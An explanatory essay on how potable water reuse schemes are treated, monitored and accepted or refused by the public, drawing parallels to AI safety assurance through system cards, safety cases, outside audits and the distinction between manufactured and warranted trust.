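# How potable water reuse programs won public acceptance, and what AI safety assurance can learn

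## How wastewater becomes drinking water, and what AI safety assurance is

Potable reuse means treating wastewater from a town's sewers until people can drink it. Utilities have done this deliberately since the 1960s, mostly in dry regions running short of other supplies. In the United States, the treated water must meet the same federal limits on germs and chemicals as tap water from any other source, according to *Recycled Water for Drinking*, an overview from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Utilities have not always been able to deliver the water to people's taps, even when it met the limits.

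In the 1990s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power planned to let treated wastewater soak into the ground beneath the San Fernando Valley, then pump it up for drinking. The plan complied with state regulations, and the utility built the treatment works and the pipeline. Just before the opening in 2000, a city councilman running for re-election attacked the project, and the water went to parks, golf courses and industry instead. Nearby Orange County opened a much larger scheme in January 2008 with no active opposition. Markus and Torres, who work for Orange County's water district, describe both projects in *How to Overcome Public Perception Issues on Potable Reuse Projects* and give the district's public outreach much of the credit.

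Water quality does not explain why some reuse schemes were accepted and others refused. Orange County used more thorough treatment than Los Angeles had proposed, but San Diego halted a project in 1999 that also relied on advanced treatment. And residents of Los Angeles County had been drinking from an aquifer topped up with treated wastewater at the Montebello Forebay since 1962. The treatment there, as the World Health Organization (WHO) describes it in *Potable reuse* (2017), is much like that in the scheme Los Angeles abandoned. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a related difficulty, since they too ask the public to rely on safety claims that few people can check.

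### A litre of sewage

A litre of raw sewage may hold up to a million noroviruses (a common cause of vomiting and diarrhoea), up to 100,000 *Cryptosporidium* parasites and between 100,000 and ten billion *E. coli* bacteria. These are WHO's indicative figures, and they vary widely because they depend on which illnesses are going round the town. The same litre also contains metals, cleaning products and medicine residues, which are usually present in billionths or millionths of a gram in the case of the medicines.

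Wastewater first goes through conventional treatment, in the kind of plant many towns already run. Screens take out trash and grit, solids sink to the bottom of a tank or float to the top, and microbes then feed on much of what remains (LADWP, *How Recycled Water is Produced*). This biological stage should remove at least 85% of the suspended solids. In 2008, the water reaching Orange County's purification plant after this stage still contained, in every 100 millilitres, about 1.4 million coliforms, the group of bacteria that includes *E. coli* (Onyango, Leslie and Wood, 2014, *Global Potable Reuse Case Study 1*).

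The purification plant adds a little chlorine to keep slime from growing on the filters, then passes the water through microfiltration membranes. The City of San Diego's *Water Purification Demonstration Project* (2013), a report on a trial plant that used the same processes, describes the membranes' pores as about 0.1 microns wide, some 300 times narrower than a human hair. The membranes hold back suspended solids, bacteria and parasites. Dissolved salt and viruses are small enough to pass through, although the layer of dirt that builds up on a membrane stops many of the viruses.

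Reverse osmosis removes most of what is left. Pumps force the water through a far tighter membrane, which holds back salts, viruses, pesticides and most organic compounds. In San Diego's trial, this step cut organic carbon by 99.6%. Around 15% of the water is left behind with the salt as brine, which coastal plants often send out to sea. Inland cities may have nowhere to put the brine, and some, including Windhoek in Namibia, use ozone, activated carbon and fine filters instead of reverse osmosis.

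Some small molecules get through the reverse osmosis membrane, including 1,4-dioxane, an industrial solvent, and NDMA (N-nitrosodimethylamine), a carcinogen. NDMA can form when chlorine-based disinfectants react with substances in wastewater, so the plant may produce some of the NDMA it then has to destroy.

The last step is treatment with ultraviolet light and hydrogen peroxide. The light disables microbes and splits the peroxide into hydroxyl radicals, short-lived fragments that break small molecules apart. In 2012, the water entering Orange County's plant contained about 100 nanograms of NDMA and 5.6 micrograms of 1,4-dioxane per litre. The water leaving it contained 2.2 nanograms of NDMA and 0.12 micrograms of 1,4-dioxane per litre, according to Onyango and colleagues. In 1999, California called for action on NDMA at 20 nanograms per litre.

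The purified water still contains traces of other substances. Laboratories working for San Diego tested it for 111 substances that had no regulatory limit and found six at least once, including an artificial sweetener, an X-ray contrast agent and an antibacterial from hand soap. Another of the six, a form of chromium, came from the oxidation step itself. All six were at least 18 times below the health benchmarks the city used, and the imported river water that San Diego already relied on contained 21 such substances.

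But 111 substances are a small sample of what people and factories pour down drains. To check for chemicals that nobody thought to look for, engineers use a cruder measure, total organic carbon, which counts the carbon in all organic molecules together. In Orange County in 2008, treatment reduced it from 14 milligrams per litre to 0.19. This means that little unknown organic material can remain, but it doesn't show how harmful that material is. The treated water is so pure that it would corrode pipes, so the plant uses lime to put minerals back before sending it on.

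### Counting the microbes

Engineers measure the removal of microbes in logs. One log is a tenfold cut, two logs a hundredfold cut, and 6-log removal leaves one microbe in a million. Each stage removes a fraction of whatever reaches it, so the fractions multiply and the logs add. Suppose that three stages remove 4, 2 and 6 logs of viruses, 12 logs in all, from water that starts with a million viruses per litre:

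10⁶ viruses per litre ÷ 10¹² = 10⁻⁶ viruses per litre

That is one virus in every million litres.

Nobody can confirm such a figure by testing the finished water, because a laboratory would have to search a million litres to find one virus. The total is a sum of separate results. For many stages engineers run a challenge test, in which they measure how many microbes, or stand-ins for them, go in and how many come out. Such a test shows what the equipment can do when it is working. To know that it is still working on an ordinary Tuesday, operators need something they can measure all the time, and those measurements are blunter. A reverse osmosis membrane may stop 6 logs of viruses in a challenge test, while an operator who watches for salt leaking through it can vouch for 2 logs at most. WHO advises designers, as a general rule, to count only the removal that monitoring can support. Its figures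 for viruses show how much that rule costs:

| Stage | Logs removed in tests | Logs credited after allowing for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional treatment | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Microfiltration | 4 | 0 |
| Reverse osmosis | 6 | 1.5–2 |
| Ultraviolet light with hydrogen peroxide | 6 | 6 |
| Chlorination | 6 | 6 |

The first four stages add up to 18.5 logs in tests and to about 8 under the stricter rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Summary of the World Health Organization's Water Reuse Guideline or Regulation* lists WHO's default targets, counted from raw sewage, as 9.5 logs for viruses and 8.5 each for bacteria and parasites such as *Cryptosporidium*. Under the stricter rule, the four stages would fall short for viruses, and a plant would need chlorine, a more sensitive check on its membranes or further treatment downstream. WHO derived the targets from a level of illness it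 regards as tolerable, roughly one case of diarrhoea per 1,000 people per year.

Plants also need a margin, because performance varies. WHO gives the example of a plant that must achieve 5 logs. If 5 is its median performance, it misses the target half the time. With a median of 6, it misses 2.3% of the time.

Microbes get this treatment because they can do harm in a single exposure, and a short failure at the plant can start an outbreak. Chemicals mostly do harm over years of drinking, with a few exceptions such as nitrate and copper. San Diego's benchmarks are based on someone drinking two litres a day for 70 years. Slow harm leaves more time to correct a fault, but it is also hard to detect in a population. In the 1990s, Californian health officials and an expert panel considered studying residents' health for the Orange County scheme but never did. The study would probably have missed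 any effect, because people move house and groundwater moves in complicated ways. Onyango and colleagues report that researchers who studied the population around the Montebello Forebay in Los Angeles found no link between recycled water and cancer, birth defects, deaths or infectious disease, although people moving house could have hidden an effect there too.

### Indirect and direct reuse

In indirect potable reuse, the purified water first passes through an aquifer, river or reservoir, which engineers call an environmental buffer. Direct potable reuse skips this buffer and sends the water to a drinking water plant or, as EPA's definition also allows, straight into the distribution pipes. Orange County's scheme is indirect, and its water spends at least three months underground. Big Spring, Texas, and Windhoek use direct reuse. In Big Spring, purified water joins lake water in a pipe on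 its way to the drinking water plant. Windhoek mixes its purified water with finished drinking water before distributing it.

A buffer dilutes any contaminants the plant missed, and natural processes in soil or sunlit water remove some of them. It also gives operators time to respond to a failure. Water passes through Orange County's purification plant in only about 45 minutes, according to *Final Expansion of California's Celebrated Groundwater Replenishment Project* (Clark, Neemann and colleagues, 2025), but then spends months underground. If something goes wrong at the plant, the district can use those months to warn well owners, shut the affected wells and bring in other water.

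Direct schemes can replace part of that time with storage tanks, which hold the water for hours or days. That is long enough to detect faults that could let microbes through, because instruments detect cloudy water or a lack of disinfectant within minutes and operators can test the filter membranes for leaks every day. Many laboratory tests for chemicals take longer, but WHO considers this gap minor because chemicals cause harm slowly.

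A buffer does not always improve the water. A reservoir can add microbes and toxins from blue-green algae, and an aquifer can add arsenic. Buffers appeal to people partly because they make the water seem more natural. Many towns that would never say they reuse wastewater draw their supply from rivers that carry wastewater from towns upstream, often with less monitoring than a planned reuse scheme would have.

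Planned schemes now operate in Africa, Asia, Australia, Europe and North America, and most are indirect. WHO's 2017 list includes Singapore, Perth, Wulpen in Belgium and Chelmsford in England. Orange County's plant has since grown to 130 million gallons a day, enough for a million people. Rules for direct reuse have come more slowly. California's took effect on 1 October 2024, and EPA records California as the second American state to adopt such rules, after Colorado.

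### What AI developers offer as proof of safety

People using an AI model (the trained program inside a product such as a chatbot) cannot see how its developer built or tested it, just as people drinking tap water cannot count the viruses in their glass. AI safety assurance is the testing, documents and outside checks that developers and others offer as reasons to believe an AI system is safe enough to use.

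The claims behind AI safety assurance cover several kinds of harm. A developer may say that its model will refuse to help with a cyberattack, will not pursue goals its users never gave it, is hard to steal, or does not encourage addiction or self-harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks along these lines. It covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available.

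The document outsiders see most often is the system card, a report the developer publishes, usually when it releases a model. The card describes what the model can do, what risks the developer looked for, how the developer tested for them and what safeguards it added. Some companies call theirs a model card.

A safety framework is a company-wide policy that an AI developer writes before it knows how a given model will turn out. It names dangerous abilities, such as being able to give substantial help in making a biological weapon, and sets out what the company will do if a model acquires one. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A public authority sets the limits for a water utility, whereas an AI developer chooses its own thresholds and makes the first judgement about whether a model has crossed one.

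Test results alone do not establish whether a system is safe enough. A safety case is meant to supply the missing reasoning. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and rail, where operators write safety cases for a regulator to examine. In AI, the developer would normally write the safety case because it holds most of the evidence.

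Outside evaluations are tests run by someone other than the developer, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. How much evaluators can establish depends on what the developer lets them see. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, and public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. When a developer gives evaluators more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing and scope of the work and what the evaluator publishes.

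Their remedy is the frontier AI audit, an outside check of a leading developer's safety and security claims that uses non-public information, including company records and staff interviews. Several of them work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have a professional interest in the proposal. They define four levels of audit, and at each higher level the auditor relies less on the company's word. The best current practice reaches the first level. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they don't think the third or fourth level is feasible yet.

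## Acceptance, trust and warranted trust

Some people drink recycled water because they have looked at the test results, some because they like the mayor, and some without knowing where the water comes from. *Responsible Potable Water Reuse* (Moesker, 2026), a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, cites interviews in Big Spring and Brownwood, two Texas cities with direct reuse projects, where 40% and 45% of the interviewees were unaware of the projects. A utility could truthfully report that these people had accepted the water, even though they did not know about the projects.

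Acceptance means that people use, support or do not oppose something, whatever their reasons. Acceptability is a moral judgement about whether the thing deserves acceptance, which includes its safety, the fairness of its costs and benefits, and how officials reached their decision.

Researchers often confuse acceptance and acceptability. Moesker found that many authors of energy technology studies use the words interchangeably, while others use "acceptability" to mean a consumer's willingness to buy, which is only acceptance in advance. Researchers in China judged the acceptability of government policies on cleaner cars by how much people knew about them.

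A scheme that delivers safe water can still fall short on acceptability, for example by raising bills beyond what poorer households can pay or by leaving the city with brine it has no good way to dispose of. Moesker and Pesch (2025), in *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, add that officials can define the problem so narrowly that only one solution fits. Around Phoenix, Arizona, public outreach presents the problem as a shortage of drinking water. This leaves out the water that goes to golf courses and citrus farms, and so the option of using less there.

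### Informing people and convincing them

Utilities that meet opposition often conclude that people object because they lack facts, and that the remedy is to supply them. Social scientists call this the information deficit model. Moesker reviewed 55 publications on direct potable reuse. The publications give many reasons for opposition, including disgust, distrust of officials, religious doubts and a sense of unfair treatment, but they mostly recommend education as the remedy.

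Education sometimes raises acceptance, as a short video did in Australia. But giving people in four American cities information about drinking water standards and regulations made no difference, and researchers in Spain found no statistical evidence that information affected acceptance of potable reuse. Even when a video makes viewers more willing to drink recycled water, it may leave them no better at telling a well-run plant from a badly run one.

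Moesker criticises the model for giving priority to technical knowledge, which leads officials to answer questions about water quality and pass over questions about fairness or local experience. Moesker also criticises it for assuming that the risks are small and worth running. Scientists still disagree about the long-term effects of some newly recognised contaminants, and about whether existing tests are good enough to detect them. A utility that says recycled water carries no risk treats these questions as settled. Some residents also doubt official assurances because they remember events such as the contamination of the water supply in Flint, Michigan, and not necessarily because they lack information.

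Moesker describes several ways officials can handle such doubts, using some terms from earlier research. Officials "close down" a debate when they try to convince people by stressing how urgent the problem is, presenting their own solution as the best one and avoiding contentious topics. They "open up" the debate when they bring in outsiders' knowledge and objections early enough to change or stop the plan. Officials who respond to people's concerns but treat the project itself as settled are "leaving the debate ajar".

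Moesker and a co-author studied reuse projects in San Diego, Phoenix and neighbouring Scottsdale, using interviews and public documents. They found that the cities mostly left the debate only partly open. All three had chosen potable reuse before the project became visible to the public, and all three played down alternatives and used reassuring language. They had practical reasons, since reopening the basic decision can delay or end a project worth billions of dollars. One Californian interviewee thought that a new water technology takes 60 years to get from first idea to trouble-free use, and asked of the public, "What could they contribute in the first 30 years?"

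Outsiders who see the plans early can criticize them and might find a fault. If an open debate reveals no serious fault, that is some evidence that the scheme is sound. A lack of objections after a closed debate is much weaker evidence, because outsiders had no chance to object.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust requires more than acceptance. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) starts from a common definition in sociology, in which one person trusts another if she believes the other will act in her interest and accepts being vulnerable to the other's actions. Someone who never objected to a reuse scheme, but buys bottled water because she is afraid to drink from the tap, has accepted the scheme without trusting it.

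Trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing being trusted. Jacovi and colleagues tie it to a "contract", meaning something specific that people expect a system to do. The system is trustworthy in that respect if it is capable of doing it. A treatment plant may be trustworthy at removing viruses but not at staying within its budget. An AI model may reliably refuse to help with a cyberattack and still give bad legal advice. People can trust untrustworthy systems and shun trustworthy ones.

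In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that public debate is nearly all about trust and hardly about trustworthiness. One reason is that trust is easy to measure. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Such polls measure attitudes, which may have little to do with evidence. For example, professional investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions of dollars, and some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children exposed to measles.

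Trustworthiness is harder to measure because, as O'Neill points out, untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, or nobody would deal with them. A good sign of trustworthiness is therefore one that an untrustworthy person would struggle to copy. In another talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill argues that people should trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest, so more trust is not a sensible aim.

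A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, takes a similar position on AI in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The report covers machine learning (software that learns from data) in systems whose failure could injure or kill people, such as cars, aircraft and medical devices. The committee wants the public to know the risks and benefits of these systems, and it recommends education partly to keep people from becoming overconfident. It does not advocate broad public trust in them.

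The National Academies committee argues that makers of safety-critical systems should have to show that their systems are safe enough before wide use. In lower-risk fields, people commonly rely on demonstrations and testimonials, and may presume that a product works until it fails, but the committee considers this unsuitable for safety-critical systems. It proposes an independent, publicly funded body that would publish regular safety results, much like crash-test ratings. Companies would report accidents and near misses to this body, and experts would keep changing the test scenarios so that manufacturers could not design a system around them. Test tracks cannot reproduce every kind of weather and traffic, so the committee also wants detailed simulations, checked against real equipment. Monitoring would continue after release because a machine learning system can get worse when conditions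 change.

The committee offers no data on whether published results would change what people think of these systems. But a dangerous car would be less likely to get a good crash-test rating than a good testimonial.

### Acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act

In European law, trustworthiness has become mixed up with acceptable risk. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) examines the version of the Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021. The Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it more. Its proposal banned uses of AI with "unacceptable" risks and required developers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risks to an "acceptable" level. Each high-risk system also had to be assessed before it went on sale. The Commission intended these assessments to ensure that the systems were trustworthy.

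Laux and colleagues write that the proposal would mostly leave it to the developer, who also wants to sell the product, to decide which risks are acceptable. They also argue that developers and the institutions using AI have to maintain trustworthiness over time through repeated checks and accountability, so it makes little sense to label a complex system trustworthy before anyone has used it.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act would make people trust AI. People who trust the institutions regulating a technology also tend to find its risks acceptable, but researchers do not know which causes which. If trust in the institutions comes first, Europeans would need to trust the Act before it could persuade them to trust AI. The final Act kept the aim of promoting "trustworthy" AI, but *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust.

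The level of illness from drinking water that WHO regards as tolerable is a judgement about acceptable risk. A utility's trustworthiness depends on whether it keeps its plant within that limit and admits when it doesn't. A country could set an excellent limit and still have utilities that ignore it.

### Two towns

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a system warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In their example, someone who trusts an AI product for its polished screen design would trust it just as much if the model got worse, so this trust is unwarranted. This is true even though polished products may well be better on average, since a company with a large budget can afford both a good model and a good designer. They also cite an experiment in which even data scientists came to trust systems without warrant.

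They also suggest a way to measure warranted trust. Researchers would ask people how much they trust a system, make the system better or worse, and ask again. The more people's trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

Suppose two towns build reuse plants and run the same public relations campaign, with open days, leaflets and a talk by a popular doctor. One plant works, but the other has leaking membranes that its operators haven't noticed. If residents have only the campaign to go on, they will end up equally confident in both towns, regardless of the quality of the water. Residents of the town with the working plant are drinking safe water, but it is only by luck that their confidence is correct.

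This is manufactured acceptance, meaning acceptance won by methods that would work equally well for an unsafe product. It doesn't require anyone to lie, since the staff at the leaking plant may believe everything in the leaflet.

Now suppose an outside laboratory tests the membranes in both towns every day and posts the results at the town hall. The results probably differ between the towns even though the leaflets are still identical, so people who follow the results have more reason for confidence in one town than in the other. Their trust is warranted because it rests on evidence that would probably have looked different if the water were unsafe.

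### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Warranted trust is a matter of degree, because some evidence would look very different if the product were unsafe and some would look only slightly different. The test is to ask: how much likelier is this evidence if the product is safe than if it is not? The answer is a ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what to do with it:

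odds of safety after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if safe ÷ chance of the evidence if unsafe)

Imagine 200 treatment plants that look alike from outside, of which 100 are safe and 100 are not. A resident near one of them starts out 50% confident that it is safe. A strict panel of experts then inspects all the plants and passes 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. Of the 105 plants that pass, 95 are safe, so a resident whose plant passed can be about 90% confident that it is safe.

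A lenient panel also passes 95% of the safe plants, but it passes 80% of the unsafe ones. Of the 175 plants that pass, 95 are safe, so a pass raises the resident's confidence only to about 54%. A cheerful brand name that all 200 plants use leaves their confidence at 50%.

| Evidence | Safe plants that have it | Unsafe plants that have it | Ratio | Confidence that the plant is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
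| Pass from the strict panel | 95 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 9.5 | about 90% |
| Pass from the lenient panel | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 | about 1.2 | about 54% |
| Brand name used by every plant | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1 | 50% |

The two panels treat safe plants the same way, so a utility with a safe plant would notice no difference between them. Neither would a resident who asked only whether the plant had passed. The resident would learn more by asking how many unsafe plants the panel catches and whether the utility would have published a failing verdict. Failing the lenient panel is informative, however, because 20 of the 25 plants it fails are unsafe.

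The starting odds matter too. For someone who believes that one plant in ten is safe, a pass from the strict panel raises confidence from 10% to about 51%. For someone who believes that nine in ten are safe, it raises confidence from 90% to about 99%. Both people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree about whether to drink the water.

Several pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they are independent. If two strict panels independently pass a plant, a resident who was 50% confident that it was safe can become about 99% confident. But if one panel mostly relies on the other's report, its pass adds very little evidence.

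These percentages are invented, and for most real inspections nobody knows how many unsafe products would pass. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an AI system should be able to pass a test only if it can do what people expect of it. In the table, meeting that standard would put a zero in the column for unsafe plants. Few real tests will meet it, but even a rough estimate can distinguish a panel that passes 10% of unsafe plants from one that passes 80%.

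### Proxies, harmless persuasion and consent

Residents cannot inspect the membranes, so they go by a logo, a doctor's opinion or what the neighbours think. O'Neill agrees that people need indirect signs like these. Shoppers who know little about computers can still compare the specification, the brand and the guarantee, which is a fallible method but not a stupid one. The AI Act also relies on such a sign, because high-risk systems that conform to it carry the CE mark. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* treats the mark as a shortcut for judging whether a system is trustworthy.

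The same test works for indirect signs. A generous guarantee costs more to a company whose computers keep breaking, so such a company is less likely to offer one. A CE mark is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Popularity is weak evidence if people are copying one another, and O'Neill rejects the advertisers' suggestion that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. Residents who do not understand membranes need somebody who does, who could have found a fault and who would have made it public.

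They also need to understand what that person tells them. O'Neill describes medical consent forms so complicated that patients sign them without knowing what they say. The signature protects the doctor from liability but doesn't increase the patient's trust. O'Neill suspects that such unusable evidence helps explain why polls showed public trust falling over two or three decades while institutions became more accountable. Simplified evidence can also mislead people. For example, school league tables that count exam passes give a pass in any subject the same weight. Even so, O'Neill rejects "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters".

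The manager of a good plant might argue that persuasion does no harm when the water is safe, since people drink good water and the city takes less from its rivers. This argument has some merit. Jacovi and colleagues grant that a trustworthy system will not betray the people who trust it, even if their trust is unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers also hold that trust can be justified by its good consequences.

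But the manager of the leaking plant would sincerely say the same thing. Trust that does not depend on water quality will not drop when the water gets worse, and a plant that was safe when it opened may not be safe after ten years of budget cuts. This matters even more for AI, because developers change models much more often than cities rebuild treatment plants. Such trust can also collapse while the water is still safe. People who were won over by a slogan can be won back by a better one, and opponents of reuse have a very good one in "toilet to tap". Utilities can still use persuasion that points people to real evidence, such as advertising their laboratory results. The town with the leaking membranes would be unwise to do this because its results would reveal the problem.

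The test also leaves out fairness. People who will drink the water and pay for it should have a say, even if consulting them provides no evidence about viruses in the water. Moesker and Pesch describe how consultation can fail to give them one. Phoenix used residents' concerns to improve its publicity. Scottsdale began earlier and held forums and tastings, but its representatives talked more about the benefits of reuse than about its costs and risks. San Diego involved environmental groups, but it relied on community leaders who may not have shared the views of the people they represented.

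Acceptability should be kept separate from warranted trust, because a town can vote fairly for a plant that turns out to leak, and a utility that ignores residents' views can still supply clean water. Experts may know best how large a risk is, but Laux and colleagues note that political theorists have argued this does not entitle them to a greater say in whether to take it. But fair consent does depend on evidence, and residents who have seen only material chosen to win them over have not had a proper chance to refuse. Before they vote on a reuse plant, they should be able to find out how likely an unsafe plant would have been to get the same good results.

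## Schemes the public refused

Between 1996 and 2006, four communities rejected potable reuse without an outbreak of illness to prompt them. Three were in southern California (the San Gabriel Valley, San Diego, and the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles), and the fourth was Toowoomba, Australia. Officials in all four places had test results or expert opinion in their favour. They differed widely in how thoroughly they planned to treat the water and how early they told the public.

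### The San Gabriel Valley

In the early 1990s a water district east of Los Angeles proposed a nine-mile, $25 million pipeline from a sewage treatment plant near Whittier to gravel basins in Irwindale. Treated wastewater would soak through the ground there into an aquifer that supplied about a million people. The Miller Brewing Company pumped from the same aquifer to make beer.

After conventional treatment, the plant filtered the water through coal, sand and gravel and added chlorine. It did not use reverse osmosis, and the district relied on the soil to remove what was left. But the plant had a long record. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Brouhaha On Tap* (1994), people in 43 other communities had been drinking reclaimed water for 32 years. Staff had tested the plant's water for viruses every month for 14 years and had found one in 760,000 litres. Researchers from the University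 of California, Los Angeles, had studied people who drank the water and in 1984 reported no harm to their health.

Forest Tennant, a local doctor, founded a group to oppose the plan and paid for newspaper advertisements suggesting that the water might cause cancer, dementia and birth defects. His better argument was about the 1984 study. He accepted that it was first-class for its time, but pointed out that doctors then did not know about hepatitis C, so the researchers could not have looked for it.

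Miller wanted to run its own tests on the plant's water. A company engineer said the district had agreed to supply samples and then backed out. The district's manager said it had offered them on condition that both sides ran the same tests, and that Miller had refused. By July 1994 the company still had not tested anything. This was a missed opportunity, because a clean result would have been unusually good evidence coming from the scheme's main opponent, which had every reason to publish a bad one.

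Miller sued in September 1994. Markus and Torres date the lawsuit to November, but the Los Angeles Times' *Storm Brews Over Prospect of Recycled Water in Beer* (1994) had reported it by mid-September. Miller's lawyers claimed that the project would "irreversibly pollute the basin". Industrial solvents had already polluted the basin so badly that it was on the federal list of priority clean-up sites. Miller insisted that it was worried about safety, not its image. Decades later, a manager at Molson Coors, which had taken over the brewery, defended the safety concerns but also called the project the "worst-case scenario" for how consumers and competitors might see its products. Mackie, in *California Water History*, also reports that Miller already treated its incoming water by reverse osmosis before brewing.

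Miller also took its fight into local politics. It gave $11,000 to a political committee, which spent the same amount the next day on two water board candidates who opposed the project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Miller Gives $11,000 to PAC Fighting Use of Reclaimed Water* (1994). Anthony Fellow, a board member who supported the pipeline, remembered opponents sending out flyers with his face on a toilet. He told Sklar, in *The History of 'Toilet-to-Tap' in Los Angeles*, that Miller spent $120,000 trying to defeat him and that he won by three to one.

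The company did better with the board that oversees the aquifer, persuading it to drop a policy that would have compelled Miller to use the reclaimed water. As the Los Angeles Times' *Brewery's Victory May Kill Water Reclamation Plan* explained, the project then had no guaranteed buyer, and lenders were likely to hesitate. Miller and its lawyers had done more to stop the scheme than the public had. In February 1996 Miller and the district agreed to halve the scheme and move it downstream of the brewery. By then more rain and imported water had eased the shortage, and the district never built even the smaller version.

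### "Toilet to tap"

The dispute left behind the slogan "toilet-to-tap." The Los Angeles Times' *Mixed Reviews for Water Reclamation Plan* (1993) reported that Miller and its allies were calling the project the "toilet-to-tap" folly, which Mackie identifies as the phrase's first appearance in a major newspaper. Sklar credits Miller's public relations staff with inventing it, but Molson Coors has no record of that, and the article's reporter knows of no record of who said it first. *Overcoming the stigma of 'toilet-to-tap' water* (Yelles, 2009) credits a Los Angeles homeowner in 1995, but the phrase had already appeared in the 1993 article.

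The phrase spread quickly because it was short, funny and easy to fit in a headline. A San Diego television station presented a series of reports in front of a toilet piped to a kitchen sink. The comedian Jay Leno joked about recycled water to the sound of flushing. Mackie found at least 83 uses of the phrase in American newspapers during the later dispute in Los Angeles.

The slogan "toilet to tap" accurately describes the water's source and destination but omits the treatment in between, so opponents can use it against a good plant as well as a bad one. In that sense, people can manufacture refusal as well as acceptance. Opponents in the San Gabriel Valley complained that the plan had no reverse osmosis. San Diego's plan included it, but opponents there used the same slogan.

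### San Diego

San Diego planned to pass treated wastewater through fine membranes and reverse osmosis, then remove nitrates and disinfect the water with ozone and chlorine. The city would then pump the purified water 23 miles to the San Vicente reservoir, store it there for more than a year and treat it again at an ordinary drinking water plant.

The city and the regional water authority also involved outsiders early. The City of San Diego (2004) dates its public involvement campaign to late 1993, months after the first feasibility study began. An independent advisory panel began meeting in early 1994. State health officials gave the project conditional approval that August. Two years later, after reviewing pilot plant results, they affirmed that the process could produce water meeting state and federal standards. A citizens' panel approved the project, and the Sierra Club, the local medical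 society and several business groups supported it. The public could comment on the environmental report before the city completed it in 1997.

By 1998 the scheme looked less necessary than it had at the start. A long drought had ended, and the region was arranging to buy water from farmers in the Imperial Valley. The city had also moved the project from its water department to its wastewater department, which was better placed to fund and build it. This meant that the project's spokespeople now worked for the department that handled sewage. The city later concluded that residents had come to see the scheme as a way to dispose of wastewater rather than as a source of water.

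Candidates in close races for the city council and the state assembly then attacked the project at public hearings and in leaflets sent to voters. They warned that unknown contaminants might get through the treatment. Engineers could answer questions about particular chemicals but had difficulty showing that they could remove something nobody had identified. Two scientific panels reviewed the project that year and disagreed.

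Some experts opposed the plan. Daniel Okun, a retired professor of environmental engineering, agreed that the technology could turn sewage into drinking water, but saw no reason to risk an accident or human error when cleaner sources were available. Balint (2004), in *Interest renewed in water recycling*, reports Okun's argument that regulators keep finding new things to worry about. Federal rules required cities to test drinking water for 22 contaminants in 1976 and 91 in 2001.

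Both supporters and opponents could cite the National Research Council's *Issues in Potable Reuse* (1998), which called planned indirect reuse "viable" and, in the same paragraph, "an option of last resort". Journalists and opponents mostly quoted the second phrase. The two phrases are compatible, since a method can work and still be a poor choice for a city that has better water to drink. San Diego's alternative was river water that already contained wastewater from towns upstream, so comparing the two sources was less simple than the slogan suggested.

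The most damaging accusation was about race. Opponents said the city would send the water mainly to African American communities and use them as test subjects. Residents near the Alvarado treatment plant told a council committee they feared becoming guinea pigs, because they believed the city would try the water on them first. The plan did not single out African Americans. The city answered that the plant served 500,000 people, from wealthy La Jolla on the coast to National City in the south.

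But the answer also meant that more than half of San Diego's residents would not get the water. People could fairly ask why it would go to only some taps, and no laboratory result could settle that question. Robert Simmons, a Sierra Club lawyer who favoured reuse, later said the city should plan to deliver the water to everyone next time. The fears at the committee meeting also suggest that five years of outreach had not reached some of the people who would drink the water.

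The city council stopped the project in January 1999, although Markus and Torres write that the county's Board of Supervisors did so. A later council resolution, reprinted in the City of San Diego's *Water Reuse Study* (2006), cites an order of 19 January 1999 telling the city manager to spend nothing more on the scheme until the city had evaluated its options. A county grand jury that had also examined the project supported it in March, but the council confirmed its decision in May. Balint reported in *City panel OKs reclaimed-water study* (2003) that the council had already spent $15 million on the project, which was priced at $154 million.

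The National Research Council's 1998 report described San Diego and Tampa, Florida, as having studied potable reuse and moving towards carrying it out. Both cities cancelled their plans, though San Diego eventually returned to the idea.

### East Valley

Los Angeles told the public about its East Valley scheme, but few people seem to have noticed. The Department of Water and Power held two public meetings in 1990 and posted notices in local newspapers. According to Sklar, no more than forty people came to the meetings. CP&DR's *Consumers Gag on L.A.'s Toilet-to-Tap Program* (2000), an article in a planning newsletter, reports at least three stages at which officials had publicized the project. Residents were still unprepared when the scheme opened ten years after the meetings.

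The treatment resembled that in the San Gabriel Valley plan. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), the treated water met drinking water standards except for nitrogen and would spend about five years underground before reaching the taps of some 70,000 households. State and local health officials said it posed no threat.

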